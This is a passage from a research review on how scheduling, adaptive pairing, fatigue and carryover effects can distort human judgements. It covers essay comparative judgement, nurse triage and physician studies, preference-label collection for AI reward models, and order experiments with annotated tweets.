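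Adaptive pairing inflates the reliability statistic because it chooses later pairs using scores that partly reflect lucky wins. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, give the example of two strong essays of similar quality. When the two are compared, one has to win, and the model gives it a very high score for beating a strong opponent. Enough repeat comparisons would bring the two scores back together, but most projects collect only a few judgements per essay. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, add that adaptive pairing makes contradictory evidence less likely. Once luck has pushed two essays' scores far apart, the software is unlikely to pair them. The estimated scores spread out, and the larger variance raises the reliability statistic.

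Hamilton and Tawn stress that the fitting procedure gives the same scores for the same set of choices, whether the pairing was random or adaptive. The two schedules differ in how often they produce extreme sets of choices. In their simulations, 100 items whose true scores had a standard deviation of 2 each took part in 20 comparisons. Under random pairing, all four correction methods they tried recovered the scores well. When items were paired with others that had a similar number of wins, three of the four methods made strong items look too strong and weak items too weak.

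The psychometrician Alastair Pollitt, who had developed the adaptive method, objected that Bramley's simulations didn't represent real data. Bramley and a colleague then collected real judgements of 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. They reported a standard deviation of 4.65 for the scores under adaptive pairing and 1.77 under random pairing, with different examiners. When they combined all the judgements, it was 1.52. An essay one standard deviation better than another should be judged better 82% of the time if the standard deviation is 1.52, and 99% of the time if it is 4.65. Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed the data with a correction that pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which had done best in their simulations, and the standard deviation under adaptive pairing fell to 1.91. Most of the extra spread therefore came from combining adaptive pairing with an inadequate correction.

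The developers found a similar problem in their own work. Kimbell's (2021) *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* describes a trial in which two teams judged the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reliability statistic was 0.95, but the two teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64. The developers' simulations confirmed that the statistic was too high in early rounds and when judges were inconsistent. In response, the developers paired work that was further apart in quality and required at least 15 rounds of judging before relying on the statistic. Bramley told Kimbell that these changes were sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was worthwhile when random pairing is only somewhat slower.

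Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, prove that scores converge on the right values under adaptive pairing if the software keeps choosing some pairs at random. This guarantee applies only in the long run, but the inflation is worst when there are few judgements. The researchers also propose a new reliability measure, which rose along with accuracy in their simulations.

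The examination research suggests that a high reliability figure is poor evidence that preference annotators stayed consistent if software chose the pairs from their earlier answers. An adaptive queue can also produce a decline in accuracy by itself. Suppose the first comparisons are random and the better response leads by 2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, so annotators pick it 88% of the time. As the software learns the scores, it moves to pairs only 0.67 points apart, the target in the original examination system. Annotators who judge as before will then pick the better response only 66% of the time.

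## Field tests of decision fatigue where scheduling was close to random

A decline over time is easier to interpret when tired and fresh people take their work from the same queue at the same time. Both groups then face the same mix of items, so a scheduling artefact can't explain a difference between them. Telephone health services come close to this, because nurses answer whichever call comes next. Researchers have used these services to test for decision fatigue, the idea that making decisions tires people and pushes them towards easier choices.

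### Tired and fresh nurses on the same phone line

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses on Sweden's national medical advice line. The nurses question each caller and rate how soon the patient needs to be seen, on a five-level scale from "wait" to "immediately". Calls reach them in a nearly random order, so nurses cannot postpone the hard ones.

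The morning and afternoon shifts overlap for part of the afternoon. During the overlap, morning-shift nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had worked for about 35 minutes and handled about four. Both shifts draw on the same pool of staff, so the groups are less likely to differ in other ways. The team also adjusted for the half-hour in which each call came.

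A separate analysis compared calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. It included only busy stretches, in which a nurse took at least five calls on each side of the break with no more than five minutes between calls.

The team predicted that tired nurses would fall back on personal defaults, meaning the rating each nurse most often gives to a type of call, such as chest pain. It also predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because sending a doubtful case to a doctor is safe and avoids further questions.

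The study was a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers see the data. The team had explored 203,100 earlier judgements from the same service to choose its comparisons. Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* shows that the team first predicted more ratings at both ends of the urgency scale. It also predicted both shorter calls, because tired nurses would gather less information, and longer calls, because they would process it less efficiently. Almost any result could therefore have counted as evidence of fatigue. After the reviewers objected, the team predicted only higher urgency and treated call length as exploratory.

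They also committed to a decision rule based on Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Each prediction had two tests, one in the shift overlap and one around breaks. The team would call a prediction supported if either test favoured fatigue by more than 10 to 1, and unsupported if both tests favoured no effect by more than 5 to 1 and at least one did so by more than 10 to 1. Any other result would be inconclusive.

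### How the Scottish study differed

Allan, Johnston and colleagues had studied a similar Scottish helpline in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019). They used records of two shifts for each of 150 nurses, collected between 2008 and 2010 for a project on stress. They called a decision conservative if the nurse directed the caller to another health professional within 12 hours. Julia Allan, who led the study, later reviewed the Swedish plan and persuaded the team to narrow its definition of a break.

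| | Sweden | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 231,076 calls, 174 nurses | 3,948 incoming calls, 150 nurses |
| Calls selected for the main tests | 9,648 in the shift overlap, 4,940 around breaks | All 3,948 |
| Measure of fatigue | Late or early in a shift; before or after a break | Calls and hours since a break, and since the shift began |
| Definition of a break | A gap of 8 to 40 minutes between busy stretches | Any gap of at least 15 minutes |
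| Protection against a changing mix of callers | Comparing nurses who answered calls at the same time, or calls close to the same break | Adjusting for the hour of the day |
| Analysis plan | Accepted by a journal before the team saw the new data | Four planned analyses of existing data |

The protection against a changing mix of callers matters most here. Adjusting for the hour removes the average daily pattern but not the difference between a busy Tuesday evening and a quiet one. When demand peaked, the Scottish service took urgent calls first and had nurses ring the less urgent callers back later. Allan and colleagues left out these return calls because the nurses knew in advance that they were unlikely to be urgent. The incoming calls left in the data at busy times were therefore probably more serious than usual.

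Nurses are also least likely to have 15 minutes between calls at busy times, so the count of calls since their last break climbs. Serious calls and high counts would then occur together even if the nurses' judgement never changed. Allan and colleagues had no data on the callers' problems, so they couldn't check whether this had happened.

### The two sets of results

In Scotland, the odds of a conservative decision rose by 5.5% with each call since the last break, or by 20.5% with each hour. Over an average stretch of just over two hours, the modelled chance of a conservative decision rose from 75.4% to 82.0%. Allan and colleagues found no effect of the total number of calls or hours since the start of the shift.

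In Sweden, all four tests favoured no effect, by at least 22 to 1.

| Prediction | Comparison | Estimated effect of fatigue (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More personal defaults | Shift overlap | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| More personal defaults | Around breaks | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Higher urgency | Shift overlap | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.102) | 22 |
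| Higher urgency | Around breaks | d = −0.04 (−0.103 to 0.020) | 48 |

Under the rule, neither prediction had support, and Andersson and colleagues concluded that they had found no evidence of decision fatigue.

The Bayes factors overstate the evidence for no effect. To calculate one, researchers must specify the effects they would expect if fatigue were real. The team used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, although urgency ratings run only from 0 to 4. About two thirds of that distribution covers impossible effects, which biases the Bayes factor heavily toward "no effect".

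If the expected effects were instead on the scale of d = 0.2, the size the team designed the study to detect, an approximate calculation from the published estimates gives a Bayes factor of 1.4 in favour of fatigue for urgency in the shift overlap, which is hardly evidence either way. The two tests around breaks would still give Bayes factors of about 10 or more in favour of no effect.

The intervals suggest that six extra hours of work raise urgency ratings by at most about 0.1 standard deviations, or about a seventh of one level on the scale. A small effect could still exist, but a decline like the one in the parole records would have been obvious.

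The two studies also disagree less than their titles suggest. The shift overlap mainly tests whether the effects of work accumulate over a shift, and neither team found evidence that they do. The studies do conflict on breaks, where the Scottish rise between one break and the next is far above the top of the Swedish interval. The Scottish rise is a d of about 0.22 when converted with the formula that Glöckner applied to the parole rulings, and the top of the Swedish interval is 0.02.

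Part of that gap may come from the Swedish study's design. A typical Swedish shift has 21 calls and two or three breaks, which leaves five to seven calls between breaks. Some of the calls counted as "before a break" may therefore have come soon after the previous break, when the nurse was still fresh. The two teams also measured different outcomes, with one using average urgency and the other using referral within 12 hours.

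Both teams inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so they could have counted paperwork as rest. Neither measured how tired the nurses felt. The Swedish result is more trustworthy because of how the team handled the mix of callers, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect from going without a break.

### Why time of day is a poor measure of fatigue

The Swedish records do contain a trend that looks like fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 a.m., 19.3% around 6 p.m. and 21.1% around midnight. Andersson and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their earlier data and decided not to use time of day as a measure of fatigue. They thought the mix of callers probably changed over the day, partly because of the opening hours of primary care clinics. Someone with a mild rash can wait for the clinic to open, so a larger share of the calls at night may be urgent.

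A call's position in the shift has the same weakness, because later calls also come later in the day. The share of calls with the highest rating seemed to rise with position during afternoon and night shifts, but not during morning shifts. If each additional call tired the nurses, the rise should have appeared in the morning too.

Near-random assignment alone doesn't remove this problem. Nurses working at the same moment get a similar mix of callers, but the mix can still differ between morning and midnight. A labelling queue that sends each new comparison to a random annotator has the same limitation if the project changes its prompts from week to week.

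In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 2 million appointments in Israeli military clinics by hour of the day. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of appointments at 8 in the morning and 8.0% at 4 in the afternoon, while antibiotic prescriptions and X-ray referrals showed no consistent trend. The team attributes the fall in sick leave to fatigue, but soldiers who wake up ill may go to the clinic first thing, which would also make sick leave more common in the morning.

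Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, used the order of 262,456 appointments with Australian doctors. They predicted that tired doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that doctors tend to overprescribe, and fewer preventive drugs, which take more explaining. As predicted, doctors prescribed antibiotics more often later in the day, and statins and osteoporosis drugs less often. Opioid prescriptions showed no significant trend, and benzodiazepine prescriptions, which they had expected to rise, fell slightly.

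The unadjusted antibiotic prescribing rate rose from 10% at first appointments to 16.6% at fortieth appointments, an increase of about 79% in the odds. But doctors recorded only about 15 appointments on an average day, so fortieth appointments occurred only on unusually busy days. After adjusting for differences between doctors and for recorded patient characteristics, the team estimated that the odds rose 8.7% for every 15 appointments, or about 24% from the first to the fortieth. Most of the unadjusted rise therefore seems to reflect which doctors and patients have late appointments. Fatigue could explain the rest, but the team did not adjust for the reason for the visit, and patients with sudden infections may get the late appointments.

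### Laboratory tests and the wider medical literature

The laboratory evidence for mental depletion, also called ego depletion, is weak. Danziger and colleagues had suggested it as the cause of the parole decline. The 23-laboratory replication that Glöckner cited tested whether using self-control on one task harmed performance on the next. It found a combined effect of d = 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Allan and colleagues accept this result but suggest that people may instead gradually lose the motivation to make an effort, a mechanism the replication did not test.

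Medical studies of decision fatigue have had mixed results. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies, 72 of them quantitative. About 45% of the quantitative tests showed a significant effect. If decisions didn't change over a working day and researchers reported every test, only about 5% should have been significant. So either decisions do change, or journals mostly publish the tests that appear to show a change.

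Counting significant results can't show whether the doctors or the patients changed. In a very large dataset, even a slight shift in the mix of patients will produce a significant trend. According to the review, researchers also defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly, which makes it easier to find some outcome that fits the theory. In the Israeli study, for example, the tired doctor's easy option is to refuse sick leave, while in the Australian study it is to grant a prescription. Both interpretations are plausible, but because the theory allows either, researchers need to state in advance which option they expect tired doctors to choose.

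### Heavy load in an emergency department

*Thinking versus Doing* (Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2026) studied 76,001 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. It looked at doctors who had too much to think about at once, which is different from having made many decisions. Doctors there usually take the longest-waiting of the most urgent patients, knowing only the main complaint and the urgency score. Among patients with similar complaints and scores who arrive at similar times, the match between doctor and patient is close to random.

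The team measured a doctor's load by adding up the predicted complexity of the other patients the doctor had dealt with in the previous 90 minutes. They predicted complexity from information recorded before a doctor saw the patient, such as vital signs, so ordering more tests didn't raise a doctor's measured load. They compared each doctor with the same doctor at other times. In the analysis of tests, they also adjusted for hours since the start of the shift, hours until its end, and load from earlier in the shift.

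Under heavier load, doctors ordered more tests but chose them less precisely. When load was in its highest fifth, they ordered about 18% more of the common tests and 17% fewer of the unusual ones in each batch of orders than when it was in its lowest fifth. They also spent less time editing notes under heavier load. Load had no effect on the number of medication orders, which the team expected because these need less diagnostic thought.

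Doctors were also 28% more likely, in relative terms, to admit a patient to hospital when their load was in the top tenth than when it was in the bottom tenth. The overall admission rate was 24%. Crowding in the department doesn't seem to explain the increase, since patient numbers were similar at times of high and low load. The extra patients admitted under heavy load seemed healthier than other admitted patients, which fits the idea that overloaded doctors are more cautious.

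The 28% figure for admissions is less reliable than the results on tests. Handel and colleagues based it on the highest load the doctor reached during the patient's visit. That peak tends to be higher in longer visits, and patients who stay longer may be sicker in ways that the complaint and urgency score miss. This would link high load to admission even if load had no effect on the doctor. The analysis of tests avoids this problem because it uses the load when the doctor ordered each test.

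These studies give little support to the claim that judgement declines steadily with each decision in every kind of work. The best-controlled test of accumulated work found at most a small effect. The claim that heavy load changes decisions in particular settings, such as the emergency department, is more credible. It is still unclear whether a long stretch without a break has its own effect, because the Scottish result has a plausible alternative explanation and the Swedish test may have been too coarse to detect a gradual change.

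Position in the queue is therefore a doubtful measure of fatigue in preference labelling. Two annotators at position 150 have made the same number of choices, but one may have read short answers at an easy pace while the other checked long pieces of code under a deadline. Annotators also usually judge one comparison at a time, so they don't have to keep several cases in mind as emergency doctors do. The Swedish result doesn't guarantee that annotators stay consistent either. The nurses were trained specialists with software to guide their questions, and a careless answer could have harmed a patient, whereas an annotator choosing between two poems has less help and less reason to stay alert.

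## Project documents: how comparisons for reward models are scheduled

AI developers rarely use one fixed, shuffled set of comparisons. Their papers describe projects that changed the models, prompts, instructions and staff along the way, usually for good reasons. A labelling project can also decide what next month's comparisons will be.

Six features of these projects could produce a trend even if no annotator ever tired.

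| Feature of the project | Trend it could create | Parole counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| New model versions | Annotators seem less decisive, because both responses are now good | None |
| Changed guidelines | Cautious answers start winning when a new instruction arrives | None that the parole studies mention |
| Topic batches | Agreement falls when an ambiguous topic arrives | Hearing cases prison by prison |
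| Selection of uncertain pairs | Agreement falls as clear pairs become rarer | None |
| Specialist routing | Labels become more hesitant when another team's work arrives | Pooling rulings by different judges |
| Annotators choosing or skipping tasks | Late positions fill up with tasks that people avoided, or lose them | Postponing long cases until after a break; lawyers presenting their strongest cases first |

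After the guidelines change, annotators would label the same comparison differently because they are following a new rule. The difference is therefore not evidence of fatigue.

### Rounds of labelling with improving models

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for its chat model Llama 2-Chat in 14 weekly batches, according to *Llama 2* (2023). It gathered new labels on responses from the latest version before each new round of training, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the responses change. The batches changed in size and content (a token is a word or part of a word):

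| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per conversation | Tokens per example | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 604 | 163 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 724 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |

The project grew so fast that the last three batches contain 45% of all the comparisons, while the first seven contain 20%. Responses became 63% longer. Meta reports deliberately collecting more multi-turn conversations, but the average number of turns was lowest in the eighth and ninth batches and slightly lower in the last batch than in the first.

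Annotators rated how much better their preferred response was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Over the 14 batches, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Meta attributes this to the improving model, which more often gave annotators two equally good responses. Tired or bored annotators could also produce this pattern.

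That is plausible, but other things changed too. Meta kept adding annotators, and the existing ones became more familiar with the work. It also asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move to more complex ones. Reward-model scores fell from batch to batch, which Meta takes as a sign that the prompts got harder. Harder prompts might make two responses harder to tell apart, or they might expose a difference that an easy prompt would hide. The weekly averages don't separate the effects of these changes.

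As close pairs take up more of each batch, the reward model's measured accuracy will also tend to fall. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of held-out helpfulness pairs in which one response was rated "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better / unsure".

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages of data collection, during which Anthropic changed both the task and the models. Workers first compared responses from a single basic assistant. In the second stage, the software generated several candidate responses, most often 16, and used a reward model to choose which ones to show. In the third, Anthropic put newly trained models into the interface about once a week for five weeks.

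In some conversations, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In others, they tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful response. These hostile conversations supplied 42,000 of the 86,000 comparisons in the first stage, 2,000 of the 54,000 in the second and none of the 22,000 in the third. Anyone who pooled the labels and ignored the different instructions might conclude that workers' preferences had shifted away from harmful responses. Grouping parole cases by prison could create a similar trend if some prisons have stronger cases than others.

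The pool of workers changed too, and Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved. They also discouraged repetition, so people who had done the task many times may have moved on to more unusual topics. Even time per label would have been misleading, because workers reported that the second-stage models were slower to use. Anthropic raised the workers' pay to compensate.

Bai and colleagues couldn't fully explain why the scores from workers' comparisons of a set of Anthropic's models were closer together than those of similar models in an earlier experiment. They point mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but also suggest that the workforce had changed, or that workers expected more because they had recently been using better models. Unlike a change of workforce, raised expectations would be an order effect.

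The models that produced the responses for InstructGPT's comparisons varied less. Most responses came from models trained on human demonstrations, and some came from models that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues changed their instructions during the project. Labellers had to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A plot that combined the two sets of labels could therefore appear to show labellers becoming more cautious when they were only following different instructions. The source of the prompts also changed, as labellers wrote those for the very first InstructGPT models and customers supplied most of the later ones.

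*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta continued to work in rounds for its next generation of models, collecting new preference labels in each of six rounds. Meta also reviewed the labels to refine its prompts and give annotators feedback. Feedback can change how annotators judge at the same time as newer models change the responses they compare. Meta trained each round's reward model on all the preference labels available by then.

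### Topics, specialists and uncertain pairs

Some recent datasets divide the work by subject. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that Nvidia released in four subsets: general, science and mathematics, code, and multilingual. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science subset, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for the multilingual subset. Scale AI managed the annotators for the first three subsets, and a company called Translated managed those for the multilingual one.

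Ratings in the three Scale AI subsets peak at a clear preference for one response or the other, while the other company's multilingual ratings peak near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. The code prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones, so the source of the prompts can't be the whole explanation, although coding questions may still be harder.

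If a project received the multilingual labels last, its annotators would seem to have become more hesitant over time. Adjusting for subject wouldn't show whether the subject or the labelling company explained the change, because the company Translated supplied all the multilingual labels and Scale AI supplied the rest.

More than 6,400 people took part, and three to five of them judged each comparison. The final dataset keeps three labels per comparison, which averages about 19 labels per person. Some people surely did far more, but a trend over the whole project could still largely reflect changes in who was working.

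The filtering may also make the annotators look steadier than they were. Wang and colleagues discarded a comparison if any annotator said that neither response was valid. They then kept the three labels that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those still differed too much. This procedure tends to remove careless labels, such as those made at the end of a long shift.

Other projects favour evenly matched pairs. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024. The site collects more votes on models of similar strength, because their ranking is more uncertain. If it favours these pairs more as it learns which models are similar, it could create the same false decline as other adaptive queues. Votes also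 surge when a new model arrives, which may attract different voters. Since users cast fewer than three votes each on average, individual fatigue is unlikely to explain much of a long-term trend.

### Tasks that annotators choose, skip or never finish

Anthropic's workers chose what to talk about, and the response they picked became part of the conversation, so a worker's second comparison depended on their first choice. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons.

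Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset, has a similar structure. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes conversations of two to four turns in which annotators choose the best of four responses. Some conversations open with a set prompt, but annotators write every later prompt. All of them went through a training phase, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations. Because annotators write most of the prompts, someone who moves from difficult questions to small talk may be quicker and more predictable by the twentieth conversation without judging any differently. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, which lets analysts compare different people's choices on the same prompt but can't replace having one person judge the same comparison early and late.

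Skipping can hide fatigue as well as look like it. InstructGPT's labelling screen had a Skip button for unclear tasks. If tired labellers use it more readily, the tasks they complete late in a session will be clearer than average, which could keep agreement high even as their attention slips. Deferrals pose a similar problem in the parole records.

Participants may also complete fewer comparisons than planned. *The urban right to AI* (2026), on AI and the design of public space, reports that 18 participants compared pairs of images in five two-week batches. At the stated rate of roughly 750 comparisons per person per batch, the total would have been about 67,500. It was 42,235, so some participants must have done far fewer. If participation fell over time, the first and last batches reflect different mixes of people. The mix of criteria could also have drifted, but the software chose them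 at random for each pair, showing three of six because all six had tired participants.

In *WorldJen* (2026), a study of video models, seven annotators cast 2,696 votes on a pool of 750 pairs, an average of about 385 votes per annotator. The interface let returning annotators resume after the last pair they had completed. If they all worked through the same list in the same order, only the most persistent annotators would have reached the 700th pair.

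Filtering by time can remove evidence of fatigue. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites, made by users who wrote their own prompts. The dataset excludes ties and any comparison on which the user spent less than 60 seconds or more than 10 minutes. The time limits are a sensible way to remove careless votes, but if regular users become hasty, the limits will also remove many of their hastiest votes and make the trend look weaker. The limits could also create a trend, for example if newer models build more elaborate websites that take more than 10 minutes to explore.

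### A project that randomised the order

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) were more careful about order in *SIPO*, which tested a new way to train image and video models. They divided 12 annotators into three groups of four, and each group judged all 200 comparisons. They shuffled the comparisons separately for each group and randomized which side of the screen each result appeared on every time. Annotators could call a tie and could take breaks whenever they needed, which was meant to keep fatigue from affecting later comparisons.

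The researchers randomized the order of comparisons, whereas the parole researchers had to assume that case order was arbitrary. Hard comparisons were therefore equally likely to fall anywhere in the queue. Chance still matters because each group apparently shared one order. Suppose 40 of the 200 comparisons are hard. On average, a fifth of the last 50 will be hard, but the actual share across three random orders will typically differ from that by about 3 percentage points. Giving each of the 12 annotators a separate random order would halve that error.

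Random order doesn't remove order effects. If tired annotators start to prefer brighter colours, a model that produces brighter images will gain votes late in every group's queue.

Other parts of the procedure would complicate a study of fatigue. Annotators chose when to rest, as the parole judges did, so breaks may have followed especially difficult comparisons. The researchers discarded answers from people who left many items blank or almost always chose the same side, and a tired person might do either. When they noticed such problems early, they reassigned the pairs within the group, presumably outside the original random order.

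Yang and colleagues used this procedure to evaluate finished models. They also collected human preferences to build 10,000 pairs of training videos, but their account of the experimental setup doesn't mention the order in which they collected those preferences. They may have shuffled it too.

### What the released records leave out

Even when a project randomises its queue, outsiders usually lack the records to check. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, released data rarely show what an annotator had already seen. The breaks, workloads and routing logs mentioned earlier are usually missing too.

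As substitutes, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest estimating sessions from the gaps between timestamps, and recent exposure from the share of sensitive prompts among a person's latest tasks. Gaps are ambiguous, as they were in the nurse studies, because a gap could be a rest, a difficult item or work on another project. The exposure estimate will be wrong if someone spent the morning labelling violent material for a different client. Public sources don't reveal how often the same people do both kinds of work.

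Both substitutes work best when analysts can follow one person's labels. *WorldJen* replaces annotators' email addresses with codes, which protects their privacy but keeps each person's labels linked. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) describes an unusually careful schedule, in which 15 experts each judged 30 pairs of paintings twice, with at least ten other pairs in between. But the released data contain no annotator identities, and unless they include anonymous codes, outsiders can't tell which repeated labels came from the same expert. A minimum gap of ten pairs is also short for people who each spent about seven hours on pairwise comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues call for repeating items across sessions to test whether preferences are stable over time.

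A project may have scheduled its comparisons carefully without reporting how. In the main text of their paper, Wang and colleagues explain how they assigned annotators and filtered labels, but they don't report the order within each subset, the breaks or the timestamps. Nvidia's vendors may have shuffled everything and thought it too routine to mention. OpenAI's labelling screen for InstructGPT displayed a running total of time, so the software could evidently measure how long people took, though OpenAI may not have kept the figures.

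*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, found no published information about how Anthropic selected prompts for preference labelling after its 2022 paper. When a paper doesn't describe the order of its comparisons, analysts should treat the order as unknown rather than assume it was random or sorted. The people who ran the queue may still have a log that shows it.

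## Experiments and sequence analyses: does the order of items change the labels?

An experimenter can test for order effects directly by giving the same items to different people in different orders. Several teams have done this, or something close to it, with tweets, product reviews and recorded speech. Order clearly can change labels. The evidence that preceding items influence labels is stronger than the evidence for a steady decline along the queue. None of these studies asked people to choose between two AI responses.

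Carryover effects come in two kinds. With contrast, a judgement moves away from the preceding item, as when an average essay looks weak after a brilliant one. With assimilation, it moves towards the preceding item, as when an examiner who has just given an 80 gives the next essay a 75 instead of a 65.

### The same tweets after milder or harsher ones

The largest effect comes from an experiment that set the order deliberately. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, a presentation of 2022 work by Eckman, Beck and colleagues, describes how 1,007 people labelled the same 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Some people saw the less hateful tweets first, and others saw the more hateful ones first. People called the same middle tweets hate speech 51% of the time after the less hateful tweets, but only 33% of the time after the more hateful ones.

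This is a contrast effect. Tiredness is unlikely to explain it, because the middle tweets came second in both orders. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because it would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points if the two groups were about equal in size, even counting only one answer per person. The presentation doesn't say how the team assigned people to the two orders, so the groups could have differed to begin with. But differences between annotators explained only about 3% of the variation in labels, so they are unlikely to have produced an 18-point gap between two large groups.

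The design is close to a worst case, because a shuffled queue rarely puts all the harsh items before the moderate ones. A labelling team could still recreate this order by accident, for example by uploading a batch of attempts to provoke harmful output just before a batch of ordinary prompts.

Such a project would have trouble separating changes in the mix of items from changes in judgement. The formula that splits a trend into those two parts counts a contrast effect as changed judgement, even though a change in the mix caused it. Ratings may also depend on the whole set of items as well as the last few. In *All set! Set effects on subjective ratings of various stimulus attributes*, by Wagemans, Damiano and Van Geert, 1,839 people rated images for qualities such as complexity and beauty, and their ratings depended on the set in which an image appeared.

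Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, asked people to rate randomly ordered texts on a scale from fully objective to fully subjective. One annotator suspected that, after several subjective texts in a row, they had started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as too objective. This is one person's impression, but it suggests how contrast might arise.

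A clear boundary between items may weaken the effect. Parra, Brockmole and colleagues (2025) showed people paintings in virtual reality. People liked a painting less after seeing an emotionally intense one, but this effect was smaller when the two hung in separate rooms. A break between sessions might similarly reduce carryover between comparisons.

### A small decline over fifty tweets

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) looked for a gradual change in labels along the queue. They used labels from 908 people in the United States, who each judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The researchers had randomly divided 3,000 tweets into 60 batches and shuffled each batch. Fifteen people labelled each batch in the same order, three with each of five versions of the form.

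The team modelled the chance that a tweet at position k receives a given label as a straight line:

P(label) = a + b·k.

The slope b was −0.00057 for hate speech and −0.00090 for offensive language, which amounts to falls of about 2.8 and 4.5 percentage points from the first tweet to the fiftieth. The slopes hardly changed when the team adjusted for annotator, batch or form version.

Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the main cause, because the differences between the five versions didn't fit the patterns they expected from carryover. They acknowledge that they can't test this with their data. No tweet appeared at more than one position, so they couldn't compare early and late labels of the same tweet.

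The fixed order also makes it less certain that judgement declined at all. Only 60 different tweets ever appeared at position 1, and another 60 at position 50. If the later tweets happened to be slightly milder, the labels would decline under all five versions of the form, even if nobody's judgement changed. Random ordering makes a large imbalance unlikely, but the published standard errors, 0.00015 and 0.00016, don't allow for a small one. They match what the standard formula gives if all 44,550 labels are independent:

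standard error ≈ 0.46 / (14.4 × √44,550) ≈ 0.00015 for hate speech,

where 0.46 is the standard deviation of the labels and 14.4 that of the positions.

Fifteen labels of the same tweet are not independent. If we assume, for illustration, that the correlation between two people's labels of a tweet is 0.3, the standard errors should be larger by a factor of √(1 + 14 × 0.3), or about 2.3. The slope for offensive language would then be about 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is still fairly good evidence of a decline. The slope for hate speech would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero, so it could easily be chance.

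The same experiment allows a cleaner comparison. Kern, Eckman and colleagues, who first described the data in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), randomly assigned annotators to the five versions of the form. In one version, annotators judged all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language. Another version reversed the two rounds, so the same question about the same tweet came early for some annotators and late for others.

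People called 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came in the first round, and 54.4% when it came in the second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues report that the 4.6-point gap for offensive language is statistically significant, and the mix of tweets can't explain it. The gap for hate speech is small enough to be chance. Tiredness could have caused the larger gap, but people in the second round had also just judged every tweet on the other question, which may have changed how they saw the tweets.

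Differences between question orders can be misleading if the form also skips some questions. Kern and colleagues report that annotators in the 2022 study labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when the question about offensive language came first. But in the second case, the form asked about hate speech only if the annotator had already called the tweet offensive. This rule may explain some of the drop, rather than any change in how people judged hate speech. Preference-labelling forms that ask about harm only after an answer about helpfulness could have the same problem.

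### When one label predicts the next

Researchers can also look for carryover in existing labels. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a worker's label for one item predicted the same worker's label for the next. Statisticians call this kind of link autocorrelation. The basic model is

Y(t) = β₀ + β₁·Y(t−1) + β₂·G(t) + noise.

Here Y(t) is the worker's label for the current item, Y(t−1) is their label for the previous item, and G(t) is a reference label for the current item, taken from experts or from the average of many workers. If workers judge each item on its own merits, β₁ should be zero. A positive value suggests assimilation, while a negative value suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which someone who has just answered "yes" several times feels that a "no" is due.

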